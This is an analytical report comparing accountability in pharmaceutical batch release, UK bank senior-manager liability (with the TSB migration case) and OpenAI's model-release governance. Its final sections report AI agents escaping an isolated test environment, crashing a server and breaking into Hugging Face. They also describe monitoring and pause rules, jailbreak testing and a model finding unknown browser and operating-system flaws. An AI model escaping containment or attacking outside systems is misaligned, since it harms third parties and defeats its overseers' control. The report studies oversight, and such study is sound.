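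Under the new text from the Council of the EU, a company that unexpectedly replaces its Qualified Person must tell the regulator immediately. If it dismissed someone the day after they refused to certify a valuable batch, an inspector would at least have reason to ask why. The rule does not require the company to explain the change, and the dismissed person would have to rely on general employment and whistleblowing law.

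Certifying a bad batch can also end a Qualified Person's career. The 2001 directive leaves member states to enforce the Qualified Person's duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. They may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. The new text extends a suspension to all the manufacturing authorisations concerned, so a person who works for several companies could not continue in the role at the others.

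Whether a Qualified Person can be prosecuted depends on national law. In England, one whose gross negligence killed a patient could face a manslaughter charge, as a military duty holder could, but prosecutors would have to prove much more than a mistaken signature.

These penalties all encourage caution. A Qualified Person who wrongly holds back a good batch is in much less legal danger than one who certifies a bad one, even though patients may go without treatment. But the employer wants to sell the medicine, which creates pressure to certify. The two pressures may roughly balance in a well-run company, but a Qualified Person who fears losing their job this month may worry less about a disciplinary hearing that might never happen.

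### Too many batches to read

The European Commission does not limit how many batches one person may certify. A Qualified Person who certified 40 in an eight-hour day would have 12 minutes for each batch, or 30 seconds for each of the 24 matters in the annex. They could work that fast only by delegating nearly all of the checking and trusting the people who did it. This would usually do no harm, because most batches are fine, so the habit would be easy to acquire.

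An inspector can't tell from a certificate whether anyone read the batch's records. Seeing 40 entries for one day in the register might make the inspector suspicious, but they would have to question the staff and examine the underlying records to find out.

The reform deals with overload in one setting, where a Qualified Person supervises decentralised sites. The Council of the EU's text requires their resources to be in proportion to the number of sites and how much the sites do. Before the regulator registers each site, the company must prove that the Qualified Person has enough resources to supervise it. For ordinary factories, the text requires companies to provide "all the necessary resources" but does not tie those resources to the number of batches.

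The rules themselves cannot show how often Qualified Persons sign without looking properly. Challenger's certificates were also in order.

### A model has no specification to match

A Qualified Person can refuse a batch with confidence because the standard it must meet is already agreed. In the example, the regulator had approved the 0.5% limit long before the dryer overheated, and neither the Qualified Person nor the factory manager could change it that night. Even if they disagreed about what the heat had done to the tablets, they would agree on how much impurity was allowed.

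No such specification exists for a frontier model. One that required new models to match an approved model would be hard to write, because developers release new models to do things the old ones could not. Developers do have capability thresholds, but they set these themselves, as Ziosi and colleagues found.

Suppose tests shortly before a launch show that a new model finds security flaws in software at twice the rate of its predecessor. The company may have no limit for that result, or may be revising one that staff wrote for much weaker models. The person signing for the model would then have to decide both how much hacking ability is acceptable and whether this model has too much, while colleagues were already preparing the launch.

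A person signing off an AI model also learns less from test results than a Qualified Person does. The tablets in a batch are nearly identical, and most patients take them as the label directs, so a statistician can estimate how many faults a sample will miss. People use a model in ways that no tester thought of, and some deliberately try to defeat its safeguards, so a set of test questions does not represent all those uses the way 20 tablets represent a batch. A Qualified Person who has seen hundreds of similar production records learns to spot an odd one. The person signing off a model gets less practice, because an AI company has only a few major releases a year, each different from the last.

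Medicines regulators face a milder version of this problem with new treatments, such as therapies that a company makes for a single patient. The reform provides for "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can try unfamiliar methods under controlled conditions. The trade article *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* predicts that regulators will supervise the sandboxes closely and could use them to work out what to require. When the ordinary rules do not fit, the regulator gets more involved rather than leaving the Qualified Person to improvise a standard.

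Part of the role would still apply to AI releases. A named person could certify that staff had run every test in the company's safety framework on the version to be released, with the safeguards it would have at release, and had investigated any unexpected results. This would catch a skipped test or a late change to a filter, but not a framework that tested for the wrong dangers, so a release duty holder would also have to judge the framework itself.

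## Senior bank managers in the UK and the TSB systems failure

A senior manager in a British bank answers for a whole area of the business, such as its lending or its computer systems, and only has to take "reasonable steps" to keep it in order. This leaves far more to judgement than the job of a Qualified Person, who decides about one batch of medicine at a time against limits that a regulator has already set. Approving a frontier model would also leave far more to judgement. However, the law that made these managers answerable gave them no right to refuse.

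### Making someone answerable

In 2012, after the financial crisis and a scandal over rigged interest rates, Parliament set up a commission to examine the industry. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) concluded that top bankers had dodged accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making", and had then faced little prospect of serious penalties. This is another example of the problem of many hands, though the word "hiding" suggests that some bankers used shared responsibility to avoid blame.

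Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. A bank normally needs a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to one of its most senior posts. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how they treat customers and markets. The regulators check whether the candidate is "fit and proper", which covers honesty, competence and financial soundness. The bank also writes a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager, and a map of how the statements fit together, so that someone is responsible for every important area.

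The regulator can act against a senior manager if it proves that the bank broke a regulatory requirement, that the manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which the breach occurred, and that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that post. A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies.

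Suppose the head of mortgages learns that one team has approved a few loans without checking the borrowers' incomes. Ordering the team to stop and asking for a report next month may well be reasonable. If the report shows that the number of unchecked loans has doubled, sending the same order again is probably not reasonable. The manager has to respond to what they know and find out what they ought to know, but does not have to succeed in fixing the problem.

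The regime works mostly after the event. A bank can launch a product or replace a computer system without a senior manager's signature, unless its own procedures require one. A manager who thinks the plan is too dangerous can object or resign, and a record of the objection would be useful evidence later, but the regime does not stop the bank from going ahead.

### The presumption Parliament withdrew

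In its original, harsher form, the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 would have presumed senior managers responsible for breaches in their areas unless they could show that they had taken reasonable steps. CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013), a law firm's commentary, opposed this presumption when the commission proposed it. The firm argued that the existing system of approving individuals had worked reasonably well for over ten years and that boards usually took the key decisions collectively. It also thought it unfair to shift the burden of proof just because regulators had struggled to win cases.

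The first argument is weak, since those ten years included the 2008 financial crisis. The second treats collective decisions as a reason not to hold individuals responsible, but the commission thought collective decisions were the problem. The argument about fairness is better. Once a bank is in trouble, almost any set of precautions looks inadequate, and a manager who has since left may no longer have the emails that would show what they did.

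The government changed its mind in 2015, and Parliament replaced the presumption in 2016 before it had applied to anyone. The change makes little difference in a well-documented case, because regulators can demand the bank's records, but it matters more when the records are thin. Under the presumption, a manager with no evidence of having questioned a decision would have struggled to defend themselves. Missing records now tend to help the manager, whereas for a British military duty holder they would be a reason to stop flying.

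Parliament kept a criminal offence for senior managers whose decisions cause a bank to fail. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the manager knew of the risk, that their conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected, and that the decision caused the failure. In the ten years since the offence took effect, nobody appears to have been charged with it.

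The lack of prosecutions is weak evidence about whether the offence deters anyone, because few British banks have failed in that time. The trouble at the UK arm of Silicon Valley Bank, which the Bank of England sold for £1 in 2023, had started at its American parent. But the offence would be hard to use even after a large failure, because banks seldom collapse through one decision, and several people usually approve each contributing decision.

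### TSB's new computer system

TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for it in 2015, partly because it expected to save money by moving TSB to a version of its own platform. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, describes what went wrong.

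Before TSB hired him in October 2015, Abarca had been Sabadell's chief process and information officer and chief executive of its computing subsidiary, SABIS. TSB then appointed SABIS to build and run the new platform. Abarca designed and managed the migration, chaired the committee delivering it and managed the relationship with SABIS. He also owned the risk, in TSB's register, that the migration would make the bank's systems unstable. The PRA did not make this combination of roles part of its case, but Abarca was judging the readiness of a supplier he had once run while also being responsible for finishing the project.

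TSB planned to switch systems on 5 November 2017. By September it clearly would not be ready, and Abarca played a major part in postponing the move. TSB then announced that it would migrate in the first quarter of 2018, but it did not finish its new plan until almost a month after the announcement.

The new plan contained 15 principles for limiting risk. Work quickly fell behind schedule, and in January 2018 TSB's risk team warned that an April migration would mean departing from three of these principles, partly because more work would have to be done in parallel. Some services, including the mobile app, cash machines and a fast payments system, had already moved to the new platform, and all had run into problems. A report that Abarca helped produce in October 2017 traced some incidents to defects that testing had missed and found that recovery had been too slow. TSB still did not formally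 reassess whether SABIS could run everything else.

After the main migration, TSB would find it essentially impossible to return to Lloyds's platform if the new system failed. Similarly, a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them.

### What Abarca relied on

SABIS used 85 other companies for the work, 11 of them for critical or important functions. TSB had no contracts with these companies and depended on SABIS to supervise them. In an October 2017 report to the board, the chief risk officer raised the concern that TSB still did not understand all the risks of this arrangement.

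On 4 April 2018, less than three weeks before the migration, SABIS asked the four suppliers it considered critical to confirm that they were ready. Three had replied by the next day, when SABIS wrote to Abarca. SABIS gave him some test results and acknowledged that other tests would take another week or so, but added, "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". It also said it expected a positive answer from the fourth supplier.

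That answer came on 10 April, the same day TSB's board met to decide whether to give Lloyds formal notice. Giving notice would mean giving up TSB's fallback of running a copy of the old system. All but one of the confirmations mentioned unfinished tasks or tests.

Abarca and TSB's other senior executives each signed an attestation that their part of the bank was ready. The attestations were identical, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS. He wrote that SABIS had confirmed it "will have performed" what it needed to do before the migration, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

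The board received these attestations in a 972-page memorandum recommending that the migration go ahead. SABIS's letter was in an electronic data room but not in any of the board's papers, so a director who read the whole memorandum would still have had to rely on Abarca's judgement of how much assurance the letter gave.

TSB did a lot of checking. Its risk and audit teams each gave the board an opinion on the executives' account, and outside consultants produced more than 40 reports during the programme. So much material may even have made the weak point harder to see, because one paragraph about the main supplier did not stand out from the rest.

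TSB migrated over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. Customer data moved successfully, but errors in configuration, capacity and coding disrupted online, mobile and telephone banking, and branch technology failed. The problems affected about 1.9 million customers and all 550 branches, and TSB did not fully resolve them until 10 December. The bank paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*, and its two regulators fined it £48.65 million in December 2022.

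### The regulator's reasoning

The PRA fined Abarca in April 2023, five years after the migration, for breaking the conduct rule on reasonable steps. It set the penalty at £116,600, 15% of his income of about £777,000 in the relevant tax year. Because he settled early, it reduced the fine to £81,620, a little over five weeks' income.

The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, and it accepted that he and TSB had always intended to migrate only when they were ready. It mainly criticised him for relying too heavily on a letter made up partly of "forward looking statements of good intention". He knew that some tests were outstanding, but he did not obtain updated formal confirmation before the board's decision on 18 April. SABIS finished the remaining tests on 17 April, the date of his attestation, so he had an obvious opportunity to ask for it.

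The PRA also criticised him for not checking whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' answers, and for not ensuring that TSB reassessed SABIS after the early services had problems. Contracts requiring the suppliers to meet the right standards were not enough, because senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities". The Bank of England added in a news release that he had not considered carefully enough whether to investigate further before reassuring the board.

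The standard was still fairly lenient. The PRA had to conclude that Abarca's conduct was outside the "range of reasonable responses" for someone in his post, so a decision could turn out badly without breaching it. A manager who had examined the suppliers' test results and reached the same conclusion might have had a good defence, even if the bank's systems had then failed in the same way.

Better paperwork might not have prevented the failure. The PRA found that Abarca's failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but it did not identify a fault that a second letter would have uncovered. Suppliers who were confident on 5 April might have been just as confident two weeks later. Abarca would probably have learned more by asking how they had tested the platform under a full load of customers, and what they had not tested.

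The PRA could identify exactly whose job it had been to question SABIS, whereas public accounts disagree on who gave the assurances about the Ajax vehicle. Abarca was the natural person to hold responsible for the supplier. But he also appears to be the only individual the regulators fined over TSB's migration, although other executives had signed attestations and the board had heard warnings about SABIS. Someone who knew only about the fine might think he alone had caused the systems failure.

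### Does personal liability make bankers more careful?

The regime applied to every British bank from the same day, so there is no comparable group of banks without it, and other reforms after the crisis were also changing how banks behaved. When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, the great majority of firms it surveyed thought it had improved behaviour. That is mildly encouraging, but the firms were answering their own regulator and had little reason to report that their managers had not improved.

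Public penalties have been rare. The first senior manager to receive one was Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, whom the regulators fined £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The fine was for his own conduct, not for a failure in an area he supervised. In 2019 a committee of MPs complained that it had yet to see a successful case against an individual after an IT failure. Credit Connect's *Regulators must act to reduce unacceptable number of IT failures* quotes the committee as saying that this "may be evidence of an ineffective enforcement regime". Abarca was fined four years after the committee's complaint.

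Few cases might mean that managers are behaving well or that they have little to fear. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that approving a doubtful project will lead to a fine like Abarca's. The expected cost is £81,620 ÷ 50, or about £1,600, which is trivial compared with the bonus they might earn for finishing on time. They would probably worry more about losing their reputation and any chance of another senior post.

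There is some evidence that senior people take their liability under the regime seriously. Several firms told a government consultation that individual accountability deterred candidates from abroad, especially Americans, according to HM Treasury's summary in *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). This does not show which kinds of candidates are staying away, and the regime would do harm if it put off careful people and left the posts to those who never think about being blamed.

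A cleaner test comes from *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), which studied banks in New England between 1867 and 1880, when a banker could lose personal wealth if his bank failed. Under the old law, much of a wife's property became her husband's on marriage, so his creditors could take it. New state laws protected the property of women who married after the laws took effect. Two men running similar banks in the same place at the same time could therefore have different amounts at stake because they had married at different times.

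Banks whose managers had married after such a law borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Bankers who married later may have differed in other ways, such as being younger. But the effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most, as one would expect if lower liability caused them.

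Koudijs and colleagues tested whether greater liability made bankers less willing to finance new technology and found no sign that it did, though they looked only at steam power, which was expensive to install. Among about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the 1870 census, those in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but it made no difference whether the bankers in charge of that capital had married before or after the new laws.

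In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, Felipe Aldunate, Dirk Jenter and colleagues found a similar pattern among shareholders. They compared about 4,200 American banks in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. In some states, shareholders had limited liability and could lose only what they had invested, while in others they could owe more if the bank failed. The rate of distress was 29% higher among banks with limited liability, so if 20 in 100 banks with the stricter liability got into trouble, about 26 in 100 of the others would.

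Both studies support the idea that people take fewer risks when they have more of their own money to lose. They are weaker evidence for the Senior Managers Regime, under which managers have much less to lose. A New England banker could lose a large part of his household's wealth when the bank failed, without a regulator having to prove that he had been careless, whereas Abarca lost some weeks' pay five years after the failure at TSB. The banks in the studies were also much simpler than TSB. A president who became more cautious could turn down a bad loan himself, but a chief information officer depends on thousands of pieces of work that he will never see.

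### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the government and the two regulators began consulting on how to reduce the regime's costs, and they now aim to halve its burden on firms. The first changes needed no new law, and most took effect in April 2026. Before then, a bank that lost a senior manager unexpectedly had 12 weeks to apply for approval of a successor and receive it. Now the bank only has to apply within the 12 weeks, and whoever is standing in can continue until the regulator decides, according to the law firm HFW's briefing *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). The conduct rules for senior managers also apply to the stand-in.

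Banks have up to six months to report changes to their statements of responsibilities. If a statement changes several times in that period, they need only send the latest version. This saves paperwork, but somebody who was responsible for a system for three months might never appear in the statements that the regulator receives. If that system later failed, the regulator would have to use the bank's records to work out who had been in charge.

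The larger changes depend on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which went to the House of Commons in September 2026 and was still there in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). The government wants to let regulators choose senior posts for which a bank could assess a candidate itself and would only have to notify the regulators of the appointment. It also wants to remove the detailed statutory requirements for statements of responsibilities and let the regulators write their own.

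Employers must also certify each year that a second tier of staff, who rank below the senior managers but could do significant harm, are fit and proper. In October the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people. The FCA estimated that the proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026).

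The case for ending certification is fairly strong. Large firms told HM Treasury they had to carry out thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. Most of the organisations that responded were financial firms or their trade bodies, so they had an interest in fewer rules. But a manager who signs hundreds of similar certificates a year could easily stop thinking about them.

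Letting banks approve their own senior managers is more doubtful. A minority of respondents feared that banks would appoint unsuitable people under internal pressure, for instance from a group's headquarters. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports a similar warning from lawyers. The argument that approval takes too long is also weaker than it was. Figures that the FCA (2026) published with the April changes show that it decided 94.7% of applications within two months and the PRA decided 98%. Still, regulatory approval is no guarantee, since Abarca held posts that required it.

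These reforms keep the central test of whether a manager took reasonable steps. Managers whom a bank appoints by notification would have the same duties as those whom the regulator approves. *Open Letter to the Dame Meg Hillier MP* (2025), from the campaign group Transparency Task Force, called the changes a "turning point for financial integrity" and warned of deregulation. This criticism seems too strong for the reforms as they stand, although a duty to take reasonable steps is harder to enforce if the records of who owed it are less complete.

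### Who answers for a bank's AI

British regulators have not created a separate senior post for AI. International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase* reports that Ashley Alder, the FCA's chair, says the regulator relies on the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for their retail customers. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA applied the same principle to AI agents, which can carry out tasks by themselves, reminding firms that the obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. For example, the manager responsible for lending is as accountable for credit limits set by an AI system as for those set by employees.

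This avoids the risk that appointing one "head of AI" would encourage the managers of lending, fraud and customer service to treat the systems in their own areas as somebody else's problem. But those managers may know little about AI, and it is unclear what reasonable steps they should take with a system whose behaviour even its developers cannot fully predict.

In January 2026 MPs on the Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain more clearly who should answer for harm from AI. In October the FCA tried to help firms by publishing *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and from firms' trials. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Firms may soon learn more from penalties. Law360's *FCA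 Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA had found failings at more than 200 companies and that lawyers expected it to take action.

The TSB case gives some idea of what a regulator might ask. Suppose a bank uses a developer's model to handle customers' complaints, and the developer provides a letter saying the model is safe and reliable. After TSB, a senior manager would be unwise to pass that assurance to the board without finding out which tests it was based on and whether they resembled the complaints the bank receives. The manager should also reassess the assurance if early trials went badly or if the developer replaced the model with a new version.

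A bank manager who relies on a large AI developer would still be at a disadvantage compared with Abarca, who could in principle have demanded much more from SABIS because it belonged to the same group as TSB. The bank is one of the developer's many customers, and may not be able to see how the developer trained the model or what its internal tests found. The Senior Managers Regime does not normally cover the developer's executives, whose duties come from other laws. If the developer will not provide enough evidence, the manager can limit the model to tasks where mistakes are easy to catch, or decide not to use it.

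## OpenAI: an advisory group, a chief executive and a board committee

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses accepts the remaining risk when the company releases a model. Staff can advise against a release and a committee of directors can halt it, but nobody between the staff and the committee has a right to refuse.

### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only "severe harm", which means harm that kills or seriously injures people in their thousands, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing danger and needs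 adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" threshold could create a danger with no ready precedent and needs safeguards during development.

Suppose a new model may have reached the High threshold in cybersecurity. Staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model has reached the threshold. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research, such as tests by outside experts.

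If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It sets out how the model could cause severe harm, what would prevent this, how well those protections work and how much risk would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release.

The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B of the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". As in the British military's rules, accepting the residual risk is a separate act that belongs to one post. But a military duty holder, at least when acting in that role, is outside the chain of people who want the aircraft to fly, while OpenAI's chief executive is also responsible for its revenue and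 launch dates. Anthropic, by contrast, requires a second named officer to approve jointly with the chief executive.

OpenAI's rules on delegation are also minimal. Appendix B sets no qualifications for the person the chief executive designates and does not require the company to publish that person's name. By contrast, the Military Aviation Authority decides whether to endorse each duty holder whom a service chief nominates for the lower two tiers.

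### How much the advisers can do

The chief executive or delegate appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and also appoints its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The chief executive or delegate can also decide without the group, which, according to Appendix B, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

The clause applies at any time, even though the framework has a separate fast-track procedure for emergencies. Such a clause would be sensible in an emergency, when a divided committee should not be able to stop a company from acting.

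OpenAI has promised to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. For major releases, the company has also promised to publish its reasoning for the decision. But if the chief executive releases a model whose safeguards the group found inadequate, the framework does not require the chief executive to answer the group's objections in writing or to tell the public that the group objected. By contrast, when Michael Griffin launched the shuttle Discovery against the advice of two senior officials, their names and reasons were public before the flight.

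The group also has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a vague standard to which the framework attaches no probability. The phrase could mean either ALARP or tolerable, whereas British duty holders have to show that a risk is both. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, criticizes the sections on safeguards for specifying no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". This seems right, although a precise number would be hard to defend without a record of past disasters from which to estimate it.

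OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions make the clause more defensible than the excuse that someone else would have done the same, which Dennis Thompson rejected. However, the person who wants to release the model also decides whether the conditions are met.

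### Earlier arguments over what had been reviewed

Before OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a joint safety board with Microsoft, its largest investor, was supposed to review new models before release. People at OpenAI disagreed about whether particular releases had passed the board's review. Their disputes came up again in testimony and depositions in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, which went to trial in 2026.

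The journalist Keach Hagey had already described three of these disputes in her book *The Optimist* (2025). She reports that in late 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and nobody informed the directors. Later, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go to the joint board. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who denied saying so.

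Toner and Murati were both involved in the events around Altman's brief removal as chief executive in November 2023, so they are not neutral observers. Still, two of the three disputes would have been easy to settle with a signed list of what the joint board had approved and which models it had agreed to exempt.

The current framework partly addresses this problem. If it is unclear whether a model needs review, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final determination, so a chief executive could not properly exempt a model like GPT-4 Turbo by citing a conversation with a lawyer. But the chief executive can still make the release decision without the group.

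### A second framework for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the older framework was still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

The new framework assigns responsibility to companies instead of people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's board of directors oversees serious risks for EU purposes. A model "may be approved" if the residual risk is low enough, but the passage does not specify who approves it. The new framework refers readers to Appendix B of the old one for more detail on how OpenAI makes deployment decisions.

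A regulator has good reason to hold a company responsible, because a company can pay a large fine and cannot resign. But a person has to read a Safeguards Report and notice if a test result looks odd. In the TSB case, British regulators fined both the bank and the executive who had vouched for its supplier. They could fine both because they knew exactly whose job it had been to vouch for the supplier.

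Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by campaigners who have criticised OpenAI's restructuring, calls the company's new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one, the Preparedness Framework. Under the old framework, OpenAI must stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group has defined responsibilities. The new framework omits the stopping rule, gives the group a smaller role and applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking the new framework, so a promise that appears only in the old one may be harder to enforce.

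However, the new framework is stricter in two ways. It covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than thousands of deaths. OpenAI also promises to write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that justification. Such a statement would have been useful for the Ajax vehicle, whose safety assurance depended on tight bolts and correctly tensioned tracks.

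The legal department oversees revisions to the new framework, though the Safety Advisory Group and several senior officers can propose changes. Material changes then go to the Irish company's directors and to the board committee that oversees safety across OpenAI.

### The committee that can halt a release

That committee has the strongest power in OpenAI's system to refuse a release. It gained its present powers in October 2025, when OpenAI, originally a nonprofit, finished restructuring. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

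The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain. One makes the Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit's board, responsible for overseeing safety as the corporation develops and deploys models. Another entitles the committee to require protective measures, including halting a release. When deciding on safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

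On paper, this resembles the independent authority that the Columbia investigators wanted at NASA. It also goes further than Appendix B, which lets the committee review decisions and the board reverse them. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework to reflect the committee's new power by September 2026, almost a year after the restructuring.

The committee is less independent than the agreements suggest. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not on the corporation's. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to add a second such director, but had not done so when the campaigners published their report in September. The two directors it had recently appointed sat on both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

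The committee's members are also part-time, and the campaigners found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone specifically to help them oversee the corporation. The chief executive can have hundreds of people prepare the case for releasing a model, and a director who doubts that case may have to ask the same people for evidence against it.

The committee has a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has not published the contract. Outsiders therefore do not know whether every major release needs the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee intervenes. Under the second arrangement, a model would be released if the directors were too busy to look at it.

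### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from the *Musk v. Altman* trial. In May 2026 Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for more information before its final review, and this had also delayed a model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

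This is more than is known about most oversight bodies in the industry, and it suggests that the committee looks at some models before release. But in the remarks that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter does not identify the two models or explain what worried the committee. It is also unclear how long the delays lasted, what OpenAI changed as a result, and whether the requests came before or after the restructuring.

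The word "requested" doesn't make clear how much authority the committee had to use. If OpenAI's managers agreed to wait a week for another test, that is evidence that they listen to the committee, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do if the committee wanted to delay a launch by three months while a competitor released a similar model. Managers may not have pushed back because they accept the committee's authority, or because it has not yet asked for anything that would set the company back much.

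The delays caused by questions may be the more important part of Kolter's testimony. A director can ask for missing data without having to prove that a model is dangerous, and managers have to produce the data before the review can finish.

### Who could have stopped the July agents

A failure in July 2026 showed that OpenAI had not clearly assigned the job of stopping work already under way, which is separate from refusing a release. The company disclosed on 21 July that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

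People at OpenAI therefore had at least two good opportunities to stop before the attack on Hugging Face. The campaigners do not identify anyone with a duty to decide, and they could not establish whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. The responders' advice suggests that staff thought they needed a reason to stop, whereas a military duty holder needs evidence to continue.

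OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring system now alerts the safety, security and research teams if an AI system has probably breached a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they "are expected to pause the activity".

This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. But the duty falls on three teams, and OpenAI does not explain whether one of them can pause the work while another objects. A research team might reasonably hesitate to interrupt an expensive experiment, and a security team might assume that the researchers understand it better. Naming one person on each shift who can stop the work alone would remove that doubt. On 9 November, OpenAI announced that it had built Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads,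 according to its *Safety* news page. The tool would make it easier to stop work, but someone still has to decide to use it.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including training of models it intended to release. It was also testing a new model, Astra, which had not taken part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It paused any work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights.

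On 18 August OpenAI said that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It restarted the run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

The finding that Astra was Critical required judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which staff told the model to break into a widely used web browser by finding previously unknown flaws. Experts supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. They asked the model to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate experiment,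 Astra took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

The security company Irregular got a less alarming result. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's test of attacks on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, but it did not break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI still chose the more cautious classification, Critical, even though that meant stronger safeguards and a slower release. It could have used Irregular's result to argue that Astra fell just short of that level.

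The challenges in Irregular's set varied widely in difficulty, and neither model solved any of the seven that it ranked hardest.

The evidence about safeguards was also mixed. In one test of the model without its other protections, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that attackers had disguised to get help with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would still have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915^10) of succeeding at least once, so a great deal depends on the other protections. These include filters that block dangerous answers and restrictions on who can use the most advanced hacking features. Four outside companies tried to defeat the whole system and found no jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI found some new jailbreaks in its own searches and took steps to fix them.

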